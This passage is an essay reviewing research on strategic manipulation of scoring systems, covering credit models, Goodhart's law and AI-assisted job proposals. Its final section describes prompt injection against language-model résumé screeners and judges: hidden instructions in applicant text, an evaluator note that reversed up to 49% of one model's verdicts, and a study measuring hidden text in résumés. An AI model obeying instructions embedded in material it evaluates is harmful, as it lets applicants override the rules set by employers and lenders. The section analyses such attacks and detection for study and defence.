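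Rewriting a true résumé can be a cosmetic change and still help the decision-maker. Suppose 100 qualified engineers apply for jobs, and a model rejects 30 of them because they describe the right experience in unusual words. Those 30 switch to standard terms, adding nothing false, and the model accepts them. None of them has become a better engineer, so by the causal definition all 30 have gamed the model, yet it now makes 30 fewer mistakes. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) follows the field's usual way of counting errors, which treats accepting a qualified person as correct even if that person changed the input to be accepted. By this count, changes harm the decision-maker only when unqualified people make them.

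Michael Spence described a related case in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where people spend effort to show a quality they already have. Suppose able workers produce goods worth 2 and other workers produce goods worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. A degree teaches nothing useful, and the effort of getting one is as bad as losing 0.5 in pay for able students and 1.5 for the others. If employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1, only the able students get degrees, because the extra pay of 1 is more than 0.5 but less than 1.5. Employers then pay all workers the value of what they produce, although the degrees have made nobody more productive.

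A degree in this example is a cosmetic change that keeps the measure accurate, though each able student gives up 0.5 to get it. It works because people with the higher target give up less to make the change. Borrowing from a brother to pay down a card could also be such a signal. A sudden drop in the card balance is some evidence that the applicant is reliable if brothers lend only to siblings who have always paid them back, but not if they lend to anyone in the family.

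A score doesn't necessarily become less accurate when people change their inputs without changing the target. The harm also depends on whether those people are mostly applicants the lender would otherwise have been right to refuse.

### Learning from the responses

The lender may not know which features matter, but applicants' responses can help it find out. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker who publishes a rule, watches how people respond and what happens to them, fits a new rule to all the data, and repeats the process.

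In one example, a university has noticed two signs of an applicant's future success: school grades and the make of car the applicant's parents drive to the visit day. The two have always matched perfectly on a common scale, but only grades affect success, and each point of grades adds one point of success. The university can't learn this from past records, because a rule with weights of 0.4 on grades and 0.6 on cars fits them as well as the true rule does.

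The university publishes that rule, and families respond by renting better cars. An applicant who would have scored 0.5 on both features now arrives in a car that scores 0.8. The rule predicts success of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, but the applicant achieves 0.5. The records of applicants who gamed the rule help the university find a better one, because only weights of 1 on grades and 0 on cars fit both the old and the new records. Applicants then have a reason to work on their grades.

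Bechavod and colleagues proved that, with enough people, this process can recover the true weight of every feature that people change. One of the result's three requirements is that the changes are genuine. If applicants forged their grades, good grades would stop predicting success, and the university might conclude that grades don't matter. The rented car counts as genuine in this sense because the family really arrives in it.

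People must also change every feature whose effect the decision-maker wants to learn, and retraining doesn't guarantee that they will. In one of Bechavod and colleagues' examples, the second feature has twice the effect on the outcome as the first, but the initial rule gives the first more weight. Everyone works on the first, so the data contain no evidence of the second's effect, and a standard fitting method gives it no weight. Retraining then produces the same rule every time. They propose choosing, among the rules that fit the data equally well, one that puts a large weight on features nobody has changed yet. This makes real applicants work on a feature that may turn out not to matter.

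The third requirement is a large enough number of people. Under the proven bound, doubling the number of features requires more than eight times as many people for the same guaranteed accuracy. The model also assumes that the decision-maker sees everyone's outcome, but a lender sees repayment only from the people it lends to, and only after a year or more. Some people with newly low balances will have paid off their debts, while others will have borrowed money for a week to lower the balance, and the lender can't tell them apart from the balance alone. It would learn the average effect of these changes, which could shift as soon as the proportions of the two groups did.

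### When people can both fake and improve

In some recent models, each person can choose between faking and improving. In the model by Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, an applicant can manipulate the score, make a real improvement, or do nothing. Improvement takes more effort than manipulation but tends to raise the score further, and neither is certain to work.

Suppose a loan is worth 1. Manipulation costs 0.1 and raises the score by a random amount between 0 and 0.2, with all amounts equally likely. Improvement costs 0.3 and raises the score by between 0.1 and 0.5. Someone who falls 0.02 short of the threshold will manipulate, because manipulation succeeds 90% of the time and costs less than improvement. Someone who falls 0.1 short will improve, because improvement is certain to be enough and manipulation would succeed only half the time. Someone who falls 0.4 short will do nothing.

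If the lender raises its threshold by 0.05, the applicant who was 0.02 short is 0.07 short, and switches from manipulation to improvement. An applicant who was 0.03 above the old threshold is now 0.02 short, and manipulates. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh proved that this pattern holds more generally under certain conditions. A lender that expects applicants to respond sets a higher threshold than one that doesn't, and then faces less manipulation by unqualified applicants and more by qualified ones. This is good for the lender because qualified applicants repay. If improvement is easy enough, more people in both groups improve.

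The higher threshold also discourages some applicants. In the example, an applicant who was 0.36 short of the lower threshold would have tried to improve, but gives up when the higher one leaves them 0.41 short. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's conditions ensure that the gains outweigh such losses. Their model also makes improvement unusually effective, since anyone who attempts it becomes qualified, even if their score doesn't rise enough to show it.

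*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) treats improvement as a matter of degree by assuming that a person who moves to a new record gets the same chance of success as people who had that record all along. The paper compares a naive rule, set as if nobody responds, with a strict rule, set as if every response were cosmetic. With a single feature, the best threshold lies between the thresholds of these two rules or equals one of them. The paper also proves that the best strict rule is never less accurate than the best naive rule, even though its assumption that every response is cosmetic is wrong.

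A strict threshold can help when raising a score also raises the chance of repaying. In the earlier threshold example, people can raise their scores by up to 0.2. If each person's chance of repaying instead equals their score, even after they raise it, applicants who climb to a naive threshold of 0.5 have a 50% chance of repaying, while those who climb to a strict threshold of 0.7 have a 70% chance. Counting wrongly approved and wrongly refused applicants equally, the lender misjudges 27% of applicants under the naive threshold and 23% under the strict one.

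Shrivastava and colleagues then tested trained models on real datasets with simulated responses. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, the error was 38.9% for a standard model that ignored responses, 32.5% for one that treated them all as gaming, and 22.0% for one that allowed for improvement. On a law-school dataset, however, the model that assumed gaming had an error of 30.1%, compared with 5.3% for the standard model. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the best possible rules rather than the ones training finds, but it makes "when in doubt, assume gaming" less safe as practical advice.

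The largest weakness is the assumption that a new record still predicts what it always did. It implies that the applicant who borrows from his brother for a week now has a 79% chance of repaying. Goodhart's law is a warning against this inference. Shrivastava and colleagues say their assumption suits features that represent skills or substantive credentials better than it suits signals. A professional qualification might fit that description, but a card balance on a single day doesn't.

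In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) study people who repeatedly take tests arranged in levels. People who do well enough move up a level, people who do badly move down, and higher levels bring larger rewards. As in the series of tests described earlier, improving can be worthwhile even if faking takes less effort, because part of the improvement lasts.

Let a unit of improvement take effort c₁ and a unit of faking take effort c₂. A share γ of a person's ability survives to the next round, and the person values a reward in the next round at β times the same reward now. Improving by one unit now saves γc₁ of effort in the next round, which is worth βγc₁ now, so the net effort per unit of improvement is (1 − βγ)c₁. If this is greater than c₂, no set of thresholds can lead the person to improve. If β and γ are both 0.8, thresholds can lead the person to improve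 only if a unit of improvement takes less than about 2.8 times as much effort as a unit of faking.

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu simulated such a ladder for borrowers, using real credit scores as starting points. With cost parameters of 0.8 for improvement and 0.7 for faking, the best design had six levels and everyone improved. With costs of 1.5 and 0.4, people rose through the levels by faking. If the designer of the six-level ladder overestimated the share of ability that people retain by just 10%, everyone eventually turned to faking and the designer lost 82% of the benefit. Underestimating it by 30% did almost no harm. A lender that is unsure how long good habits last should therefore assume that they fade quickly.

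Their model also includes a "leg-up" effect, in which reaching a higher level raises a person's ability, for example because better students get more of a teacher's attention. Someone who fakes the first test may therefore become qualified later. In lending, a cosmetic change might get an applicant a cheap loan. Using the loan to pay off expensive debts could then make the applicant a better risk, though the cosmetic change alone would not have.

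In all of these models, repeated checks or higher thresholds can make improvement more attractive. It is uncertain how well the models describe real applicants, because they all calculate people's responses rather than measure how people actually divide their effort between faking and improving.

### Is a cosmetic change dishonest?

Researchers often describe cosmetic changes as cheating. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu call improvement "honest" and use "gaming" and "cheating" interchangeably. This language is partly justified in the case of the brother's loan. The applicant gets the loan by leading the lender to believe that he usually owes little, which he knows is false. If the lender loses money on such loans, it may recover it by charging other borrowers more.

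But the applicant hasn't lied, because the balance he presented was correct. A loan officer who leaves out a customer's debts enters false information, which is dishonest whether or not it changes the score. True statements can also mislead, so the applicant may still be at fault, but his case is less serious than the officer's.

The causal definition also doesn't depend on whether someone was dishonest. The 30 engineers who reworded their résumés gamed the model in the causal sense but deceived nobody. Someone who lies about her income to get a free place on a training course, and learns a trade there, has improved by dishonest means. Miller and colleagues note that people who call gaming bad and improvement good are usually taking the decision-maker's side. They cite other researchers who argue that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how an algorithm treats them.

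*Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) develops this criticism. It argues that most models treat the evaluator as neutral and only the person being evaluated as suspect. Evaluators have interests too, and they may design a test to serve those interests at the expense of what society relies on the test for. The paper's model therefore includes society as a third party, alongside the subject and the evaluator. It distinguishes whether an applicant passes the test, whether she has the quality the evaluator wants, and whether she has the quality society wants the test to find.

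Laufer and colleagues' main example is an invented law firm that invites candidates to play golf because it wants to hire people from wealthy families. Some real American law schools offer golf lessons, often aimed at women, so that students won't miss out on professional contacts. Suppose a very good law student from a poor family takes lessons, plays well enough and gets the job. Golf didn't make her a better lawyer, so by the causal definition she gamed the test. She lacks the wealthy background the firm was secretly looking for, but she has the quality society wants law firms to reward. Laufer and colleagues think that what she did may be ethically acceptable.

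They accept that people can reasonably be blamed for cheating in a maths test or embellishing a résumé, and that those who game a sound test are usually presumed to have acted wrongly. But they argue that if a test is discriminatory, elitist or far too demanding, some of the responsibility for strategic behaviour moves to the evaluator.

The evaluator and the subject can also both benefit while someone else loses. Laufer and colleagues cite a study of 200 American colleges and universities in which the share of A grades rose from 15% in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Students want high grades, and universities want satisfied graduates who find jobs and make donations. Employers then learn less from the grades. Treating gaming as something subjects do to evaluators misses this problem, because nobody has deceived the evaluator.

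This approach requires someone to say what society wants, but Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that society has no single set of goals and that a formal model can't settle the ethical question. Almost anyone refused a loan could find something unfair in the score and claim an excuse. A justified response can also disadvantage other people. The golf lessons help the students who take them, but the firm keeps its preference, and an equally good student whose law school has no golf course may lose the job.

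Even so, asking about the evaluator's purpose gives sensible answers where the causal definition doesn't help. The American health score that predicted spending was low for some very ill patients because they had received little care in the past. Suppose a doctor ordered extra tests for such a patient to raise her recorded costs. The tests would have gamed the score, raising it without making her any sicker, but they would also have served the score's purpose by helping to get nursing care to someone who needed it.

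The lender's purpose is easier to defend, because it wants to know who will repay, and a default usually harms the borrower too. This counts against an applicant who uses a week's loan to hide a likely default. The case is different for a sound borrower with a true score of 0.6 in the threshold game, where the lender demands 0.7 because it expects people to inflate their scores. If she also borrows from her brother for a week, the lender correctly believes that she will repay. Under its own rule, it would have refused her if she had presented her real record.

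## When shaped inputs destroy information and when they do not

The argument's last premise is that some applicants change their input more than others. If everyone made the same change, the lender could correct for it, just as someone who knows a clock is always ten minutes fast can still use it to tell the time.

### Equal and unequal changes

Suppose the lender scores applicants on a single feature x, and that on clean data the expected outcome y follows a straight line:

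y = b + wx

Here b is the intercept, the starting value that everyone gets, and w is the slope, the weight on the feature. Now every applicant adds the same amount d to x and the outcomes stay as they were. The lender sees x̃ = x + d, so x = x̃ − d, and

y = b + w(x̃ − d) = (b − wd) + wx̃.

The slope is the same as before and the intercept is lower by wd. Anyone who ranked above another applicant still does.

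The lender's formula gives card use, the share of the credit limit in use, a weight of −2.0. If every applicant lowers the reported share by 20 percentage points, every total rises by 0.4, and the lender can undo this by lowering its intercept from 2.0 to 1.6. Until it does, it approves people whose chance of repaying is as low as 67%, and it loses about 49 on average on a loan to someone with that chance. The lender can make the correction only after it finds out about the change or sees loans go bad.

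Now suppose that half of the applicants add 2 to x and the rest add nothing, for reasons unrelated to their true x or to whether they will repay. The standard way to fit a line, least squares, sets the slope to the covariance of the feature and the outcome (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of the feature. If the true x has a variance of 1, its covariance with the outcome is w. The additions don't change that covariance, because they have nothing to do with the outcome. But they average 1, and every applicant's addition is either 1 above or 1 below that average, so they have a variance of 1 themselves. The fitted slope is therefore

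w / (1 + 1) = w/2.

The feature now explains half as much of the variation in outcomes as before. If the true values follow a bell curve, about 21% of pairs of applicants appear in the wrong order. Refitting gives the lender the best weight for the new data, but it can't recover the lost information, because a natural 3 looks the same as a 1 with 2 added.

The damage depends on the mix of people who change and people who don't:

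| Share of applicants who add 2 | Variance of the additions | Slope after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | w |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.74w |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50w |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.74w |
| 100% | 0 | w |

The lender is no worse off when 90% of applicants inflate the feature than when 10% do.

Unequal changes are sometimes harmless too. Suppose everyone closes half the gap between their true x and 10. Someone with a true value of 4 adds 3 and presents 7, while someone with 8 adds 1 and presents 9. Each presented value can come from only one true value, so the lender can recover the true value with x = 2x̃ − 10, and the slope doubles to 2w. The premise should therefore be that information is lost when people with different true values present the same record. Unequal changes cause this only if they vary among people with the same true value or move people with different true values to the same presented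 value.

### A model of credit risk

How much people change their inputs depends on what they gain and what they give up by doing so. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, by Gamba and Hennesy, includes both in a model of lending. The lender uses clean data on one feature, x, to learn the true intercept b and slope w in F(b + wx), where F converts a score into a probability of repayment, as the logistic formula does. The lender then publishes a model to new borrowers, who can inflate x before they report it.

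This lender refuses nobody. It calculates each borrower's probability p of repaying and sets an interest rate at which it expects to earn as much as on a safe investment. If safe investments pay nothing and the lender recovers half of the loan after a default, the rate is

0.5/p − 0.5.

A borrower who raises p from 0.50 to 0.55 cuts the rate by 9.1 percentage points, while one who raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts the rate by only 2.9. Weaker borrowers therefore have more reason to manipulate.

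Gamba and Hennesy consider two kinds of cost. With a fixed-size change, a borrower either adds a set amount to x or leaves it alone, and the cost varies from person to person and is hidden from the lender. With a quadratic cost, a borrower can add any amount m at a cost of cm²/2, so doubling the change quadruples the cost.

Suppose the lender publishes the weights it fitted to clean data and later refits them to what borrowers reported. If x never predicted repayment, the weights don't change. If it did, Gamba and Hennesy prove that the intercept, the slope, or both must fall. In their numerical examples, the intercept changed more than the slope. With quadratic costs, the slope rose because weak borrowers added more to x than strong ones did, which brought the reported values closer together, as in the example where everyone closes half the gap. With fixed-size changes, the slope fell when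 x was a weak predictor and could rise when x was a strong one.

The loss of accuracy in these examples is tiny. In one with fixed-size changes, the average squared error rose by at most about 0.00004, from roughly 0.2. But the borrowers in that example can add only 0.2 to a feature that ranges from 0 to 1.8, so their additions have a variance of at most 0.01, compared with 0.27 for the feature. The result is a poor guide to larger changes, such as an applicant cutting a card balance by three-quarters for a week.

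### When every borrower manipulates

A posted model is stable if refitting it on the reports of borrowers who respond to it gives the same model. Economists would call this a Nash equilibrium. If the feature is useful, the clean model is never stable. A model that ignores the feature is not stable either, because borrowers would have no reason to inflate it, and the lender would see from their honest reports that the feature predicts repayment.

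With fixed-size changes, there can be a stable model in which every borrower manipulates and the lender loses nothing. Suppose the true probability of repayment is 0.5 + 0.25x, with x between 0 and 1.8, and manipulation adds 0.2 to x and so 0.05 to the assessed probability. The best borrower gains least, going from 0.95 to 1.00 and saving 2.6 percentage points of interest. If manipulation costs nobody more than 2.5% of the loan, everyone does it. The lender refits and finds the old slope with an intercept of 0.45. Under this new model the best borrower saves 2.9 points by manipulating, so everyone carries on, and the lender's estimates are exactly right again:

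0.45 + 0.25(x + 0.2) = 0.5 + 0.25x.

One round of refitting is enough to get there. The borrowers are worse off, because they pay for the manipulation and get the same interest rate they would have had if nobody could manipulate. But a borrower who stops manipulating is charged more. Someone with a true probability of 0.95 who reports honestly now looks like a 0.90 and pays 5.6% instead of 2.6%. Gamba and Hennessy liken this to a 1989 model by the economist Jeremy Stein, in which company managers inflate their earnings even though investors see through it.

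A lender that anticipates manipulation may want to encourage it. As the table showed, unrelated additions do no harm if either nobody or everybody makes them. When the feature predicts repayment strongly, most borrowers manipulate it anyway, and the lender can draw in the rest by posting a slope above the true one. When the feature predicts repayment weakly, the lender does better with a slope below the true one, which deters most borrowers from manipulating. Gamba and Hennessy found both patterns in their numerical examples with fixed-size changes. With quadratic costs, planning ahead made almost no difference to the weights. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, instead advise relying less on such data.

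In practice, it would be hard to get everyone to make the same change. Some applicants can't, because they have no brother with spare cash, and others may have no reason to. An interest rate that falls with every improvement gives even the best borrower a reason to inflate x. A cut-off, as in the threshold example, gives a reason only to people just below it, so it tends to produce the mixture of changed and unchanged records that does the most damage.

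### Goodhart on fitted models

When data scientists fit a model, they often add a penalty for large weights to guard against overfitting. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and Lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), co-written by the economist the law is named after, shows that people's manipulation of their inputs is a separate reason to use these penalties.

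Suppose an applicant gains 1 for each extra point of score and loses cm²/2 by changing a feature by m. If the feature has a weight of w, the applicant's best change is w/c, which inflates the score by w²/c. With several features, the total inflation is the sum of the squared weights divided by c, and Ridge penalises this sum of squares. If c is 1, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 lead to inflation of 0.10, while two weights of 0.2 lead to 0.08. If the loss is instead almost zero up to some limit and extremely large beyond it, people change every feature by about that limit, whatever its weight. The inflation is then proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which Lasso penalises.

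In this simple case everyone inflates their score by the same amount, so lowering the intercept would correct the scores. This no longer works if the cost depends on the percentage by which someone changes a feature. An applicant with savings of 10,000 could then add 1,000 as easily as someone with 1,000 could add 100. Hennessy and Goodhart conclude that the standard penalties are inappropriate under such costs. For either kind of cost, they propose testing each candidate set of weights on past records, altered as people facing those weights would have altered them. The designer has to know what the changes cost, and a lender usually doesn't.

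### When the record reveals who can game it

If some people can improve their records more easily than others, and the lender can't see these differences, a record mixes two facts about a person. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, call these the natural action, which is what someone would do if nobody were judging them, and gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on it. They find that as the stakes rise, the observed action becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action.

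Suppose that the value a person presents equals their natural value plus the product of their gaming ability and the stakes. Let natural value and gaming ability be unrelated, each with a variance of 1. Natural differences then account for 80% of the variation in what the lender sees when the stakes are 0.5, 50% when they are 1, and 20% when they are 2. When the stakes are 2, a low card balance mainly identifies people who have a brother willing to help pay it down. The lender would also mark down people who have the means to game the score but think it wrong, because reluctance has the same effect as inability.

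Frankel and Kartik also show that letting more people see an action can make it less informative for those who could already see it. If landlords began checking the same card balances as the lender, borrowers would have more reason to lower them just to look good. The lender would then learn less from the balances, even though its own rule had not changed.

### When skill at polishing goes with quality

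Gamba and Hennesy assume that how hard it is for a borrower to manipulate a feature is unrelated to whether the borrower repays, except through x. Their finding that a useless feature stays useless after borrowers manipulate it depends on this assumption. This assumption doesn't hold for degrees in Spence's job market model, because able students find them easier to get.

Language models have made this a practical question for written applications. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of a pitch as the sum of the writer's effort, the writer's expertise, the boost from AI if it is available, and chance. In their model all writers end up making the same effort, so only the other three parts differ between pitches. Suppose expertise and chance each have a variance of 1. Without AI, expertise then accounts for half of the variation in pitches.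 Now add an AI boost that also has a variance of 1 and has a correlation of r with expertise. The share becomes

(1 + r)² / (3 + 2r).

If the boost is unrelated to expertise, the share falls to a third. If novices tend to get a larger boost (r = −0.5), the share falls to an eighth. If experts tend to get a larger boost (r = 0.5), the share rises to 56%, and the pitches are more informative than they were without AI. The break-even point is about r = 0.37, so pitches become less informative even if AI helps experts slightly more than novices.

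Cowgill and colleagues mention an informal test by Cleo Abram, a science presenter. She and a trained artist each made pictures with and without an AI image generator, and about 3,000 people rated the pictures without knowing who had made them. AI improved both people's pictures, but the artist, who could write instructions about specific techniques and art history, gained much more. A test with one artist and one novice is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a tool that anyone can use might widen the gap between artists and novices.

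### What a tailored proposal was worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, nearly two years on either side of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a button that writes a proposal for them, and employers can't see who used it.

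A language model graded the proposals on nine criteria. The five that concerned how well a proposal fit the job, such as whether the worker had clearly read the description, counted double. Proposals copied almost word for word from an earlier one got no credit for fit. Final scores ranged from 0 to 18. They averaged 5.2 before ChatGPT and 7.5 from late March 2024. In that later period, proposals written with the site's button averaged 11.9.

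Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. In the last four months of the data, this had fallen to $15. Employers had good reason to give proposals less weight, because proposals had become less informative about how well the job would go. Among 8,185 workers hired in the earlier period, each extra point in the proposal's score was associated with about a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Among 1,659 workers hired in the last four months, there was no detectable relation, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a relation as strong as the earlier one.

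The timing data suggest why. Before ChatGPT, workers spent about a minute and a half on average reading a job description and writing a proposal. The same worker wrote a better-fitting proposal when spending longer, and workers who spent longer were more likely to do the job well. They were still more likely to do it well after ChatGPT, but employers never see how long a worker spent. Employers had been inferring it from the text, and for proposals written with the site's button, more time now went with a slightly lower score.

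The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and language models may have changed which coding tasks people outsource. But the value employers placed on a good proposal began to fall soon after ChatGPT appeared and fell further after the site introduced its button, so the most likely cause is that proposals became easier to write. Proposal scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer helped employers pick good workers.

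Galdin and Silbert also estimated how much harm the loss of this signal could do. They fitted a model of the market to pre-ChatGPT data and simulated hiring if workers could compete only on price and visible facts such as reputation. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they were hired less often when price counted for more. Total gains to workers and employers fell by only about 1%, and employers were very slightly better off because they paid lower wages.

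These figures describe a market with no informative proposals, and nobody has observed such a shift in who gets hired. In the real data, the share of jobs completed after ChatGPT's release was 99% of its earlier level. That doesn't show that employers chose as well as before, since language models may also have helped weaker programmers finish their work.

### An experiment with known experts

On Freelancer.com, nobody knows a worker's true ability. Cowgill and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting 343 people whose experience they knew. Some had worked in either data science or management consulting, and wrote to an employer in each field. Others had run businesses in either retail or education, and pitched a business idea in each. Everyone wrote once as an expert and once as a novice. They first wrote each pitch without ChatGPT and then could improve it with ChatGPT.

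The researchers then asked 801 people with hiring or investing experience in these fields to judge eight pitches each. They told the judges which pitches ChatGPT had helped with, and asked how likely it was that each writer had real experience. In proportional terms, the judges' errors and uncertainty were 4% to 9% greater for pitches written with ChatGPT. The plain average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

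The judges had little accuracy to lose. On average, they gave experts about a 47% chance of being experts and gave novices about a 43% chance. Answering 50% every time would have produced a squared error of 0.25, lower than theirs. The loss of accuracy could be larger where written applications reveal more to begin with, as they seem to have done on Freelancer.com.

The judges rated the pitches slightly higher when writers used ChatGPT, but put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without it. They had allowed for the general rise in polish, much as the lender does when it lowers its intercept, but they couldn't allow for ChatGPT helping some writers more than others. ChatGPT also raised the amount they said they would pay for a further check, such as a background investigation, by about $2 from $37.

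Among writers from countries where English isn't a main language, however, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, perhaps because people who have worked in education know the field's English terms and can tell when ChatGPT gets them wrong. Typical squared errors fell by about 16% for these writers and rose by about 19% for writers from English-speaking countries. This fits the prediction that AI can make applications more informative, but the evidence is not strong, because *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* also measures how uncertain the judges were, and on that measure the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

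### Does a measure cease to be good once it is a target?

A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target, contrary to Strathern's claim that it stops being a good measure. Employers on Freelancer.com had been choosing workers partly by their proposals for years, and the proposals still predicted good work, probably because employers used them. If employers had ignored proposals, careful workers would have had no reason to spend extra time on them, and the text would have revealed less about who was careful. Proposals lost their value when a new tool let workers write good ones quickly, which workers had a reason to do because employers were judging them by their proposals.

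The sentence is also wrong about Gamba and Hennesy's lender, whose feature keeps some weight in every stable model and can keep all of its predictive power. Goodhart's own remark about regularities is more accurate, because the old weights stop being correct whenever a useful feature can be manipulated. But his word "collapse" is too strong for a change that a new intercept can repair.

The lender can check which kind of change has occurred by comparing repayment rates across score bands. Suppose that before the announcement, 90% of borrowers in the top band repaid, as did 78% in the next band. If the rates a year later are 85% and 73%, the scores are too high but still separate safer borrowers from riskier ones, and the lender should stop lending to the lower band. If they are 82% and 81%, lending to both bands is still profitable, but the difference between them has almost disappeared,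 and changing the model's intercept won't restore it.

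## Text written for a language model that judges

So far the lender has scored applicants on a few numbers. Suppose it also asks them for a letter about their finances and has a language model rate each letter from 0 to 10. Applicants can then influence the rating through wording, order, tone and length, which they can change in minutes without borrowing money. Employers already use language models to screen résumés, and some scientific journals and conferences use them to help review papers.

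### Evidence, persuasion and instruction

A letter can raise its rating by offering evidence, meaning claims that bear on the target, such as the date a car loan will be paid off. False claims also count as evidence, because the model is still judging a claim about the applicant, as the lender intended. A letter can also persuade by style, if the same claims earn a higher rating in different words, or it can contain an instruction to give a particular rating.

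Language models do respond to evidence. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) deleted three required qualifications from each of a set of résumés that had met every requirement for 14 jobs. With all four models tested, the average score out of 100 fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs. Yes-or-no decisions were much less sensitive. One model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, shortlisted the weakened résumé less often in only two of the jobs. Order also mattered when the models compared two résumés, as they picked the stronger one more often if it came second.

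Instructions in an applicant's letter can work because a language model processes the letter and the lender's prompt as one sequence of text. The prompt describes the task and the rating scale, and the lender's software adds the letter to it. In the lender's original formula, an applicant can enter any card balance but can't change its weight of −2.0. With a language model, the rule and the applicant's record are both made of words, so words in the record can act as part of the rule. Developers train models to give some parts of the input priority over others, which makes a model likely, but not certain, to keep the rule and the record separate.

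### Is an instruction a cosmetic change?

By the causal definition, an instruction to the model is purely cosmetic, because it raises the rating without improving the applicant's chance of repaying. The lender also loses the same amount on a bad loan whether the applicant got it through an instruction or a flattering letter. On this view, an instruction differs from other cosmetic changes only in that it takes almost no effort.

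An instruction to the model exploits a different fault, which is that the model can't reliably tell whether the writer has the authority to give it. Roy and colleagues distinguish weighing evidence from having the authority to change a rule. A recruiter who decides that an unusual career satisfies a requirement is weighing evidence, while a recruiter who waives the requirement is using authority, which the employer may have given only to a senior administrator. The same sentence waiving a requirement is a valid exception if the administrator writes it and an attack if the candidate does, and a model can't tell which from the wording alone, however well it understands the job.

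A model can also be good at weighing evidence but bad at ignoring instructions. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 "decision models", which answer a fixed question about a text with a probability instead of writing a reply. The models had to choose the better of two answers, and Subramanian then inserted a note to the evaluator in the worse answer. Mercury-Decide was among the most accurate models without the note, but the note reversed 49% of its correct verdicts. Microsoft Decision-1 was less accurate on most of the tests, yet the note reversed only 3.4% of its correct verdicts.

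An instruction is therefore cosmetic in its effect, but it works because the model fails to separate data from commands. This difference matters mainly for the remedy. If the lender's model could separate the two perfectly, instructions would stop working, but a polished letter or a false claim would work as well as before.

Some texts fall between these categories. A bare assertion that the candidate is outstanding contains no order or evidence, so it is closest to persuasion. A request that the reader accept loosely related experience as proof of a skill doesn't demand a particular result, but it is meant to change the standard. Roy and colleagues included such requests among their attacks.

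### What 200,000 résumés contained

The best evidence on how often applicants try this comes from hireEZ, a recruiting platform. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés for text that software would extract but a person would not see (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). The set included 83,277 résumés from a system that matches candidates to jobs, dated July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from many employers' application systems and went back to July 2019.

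The researchers built two detectors. The first used rules to find passages that a person probably couldn't see, then had a language model judge whether each was an attempt to influence software or an accident of formatting. The second gave a model both images of the pages and the extracted text, and asked it what appeared only in the text. Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés, and the researchers checked some of these by hand:

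| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

These checks imply that the first detector was correct on 86% of the résumés it flagged and the second on 93%. The researchers used the first for the full count because running it on all the résumés cost about $20, compared with $2,680 for the second. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

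Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because a detector can miss hidden text. But the count also includes false alarms, and without them the share would be about 0.9%. The check of 100 unflagged résumés gives little evidence of how many the detectors missed. If 2% of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still have about a 13% chance of containing none.

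The hidden text consisted only of professional content, such as lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, in 90.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching system and 95.7% of those from the employers' systems. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction. Zhang and colleagues count all the hidden text as prompt injection, but most of it is padded or false evidence. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before screening by language models was common, presumably to match keyword searches.

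Hiding skills in a résumé may be more reliable than hiding commands. Many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and this step could discard a hidden command but keep a hidden skill. The use of hidden skills also explains why general-purpose detectors did badly. In a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text, two detectors caught only five and seven of the 100. A third caught 87 by flagging nearly every résumé.

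The study's abstract reports a noticeable rise in hidden text over the past one to two years, while its introduction describes a slight recent decline. In the longer series, the share with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching system, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The researchers suggest that publicity caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation.

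The number of résumés with hidden text in the matching system grew because the total number of résumés grew faster than the share with hidden text fell. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University press release, reports that the number with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. If the share fell by a third over that time, the platform must have been handling about ten times as many résumés at the end. The sevenfold rise is a reason for hireEZ to hire more moderators, but it isn't evidence that the typical applicant has become more likely to hide text.

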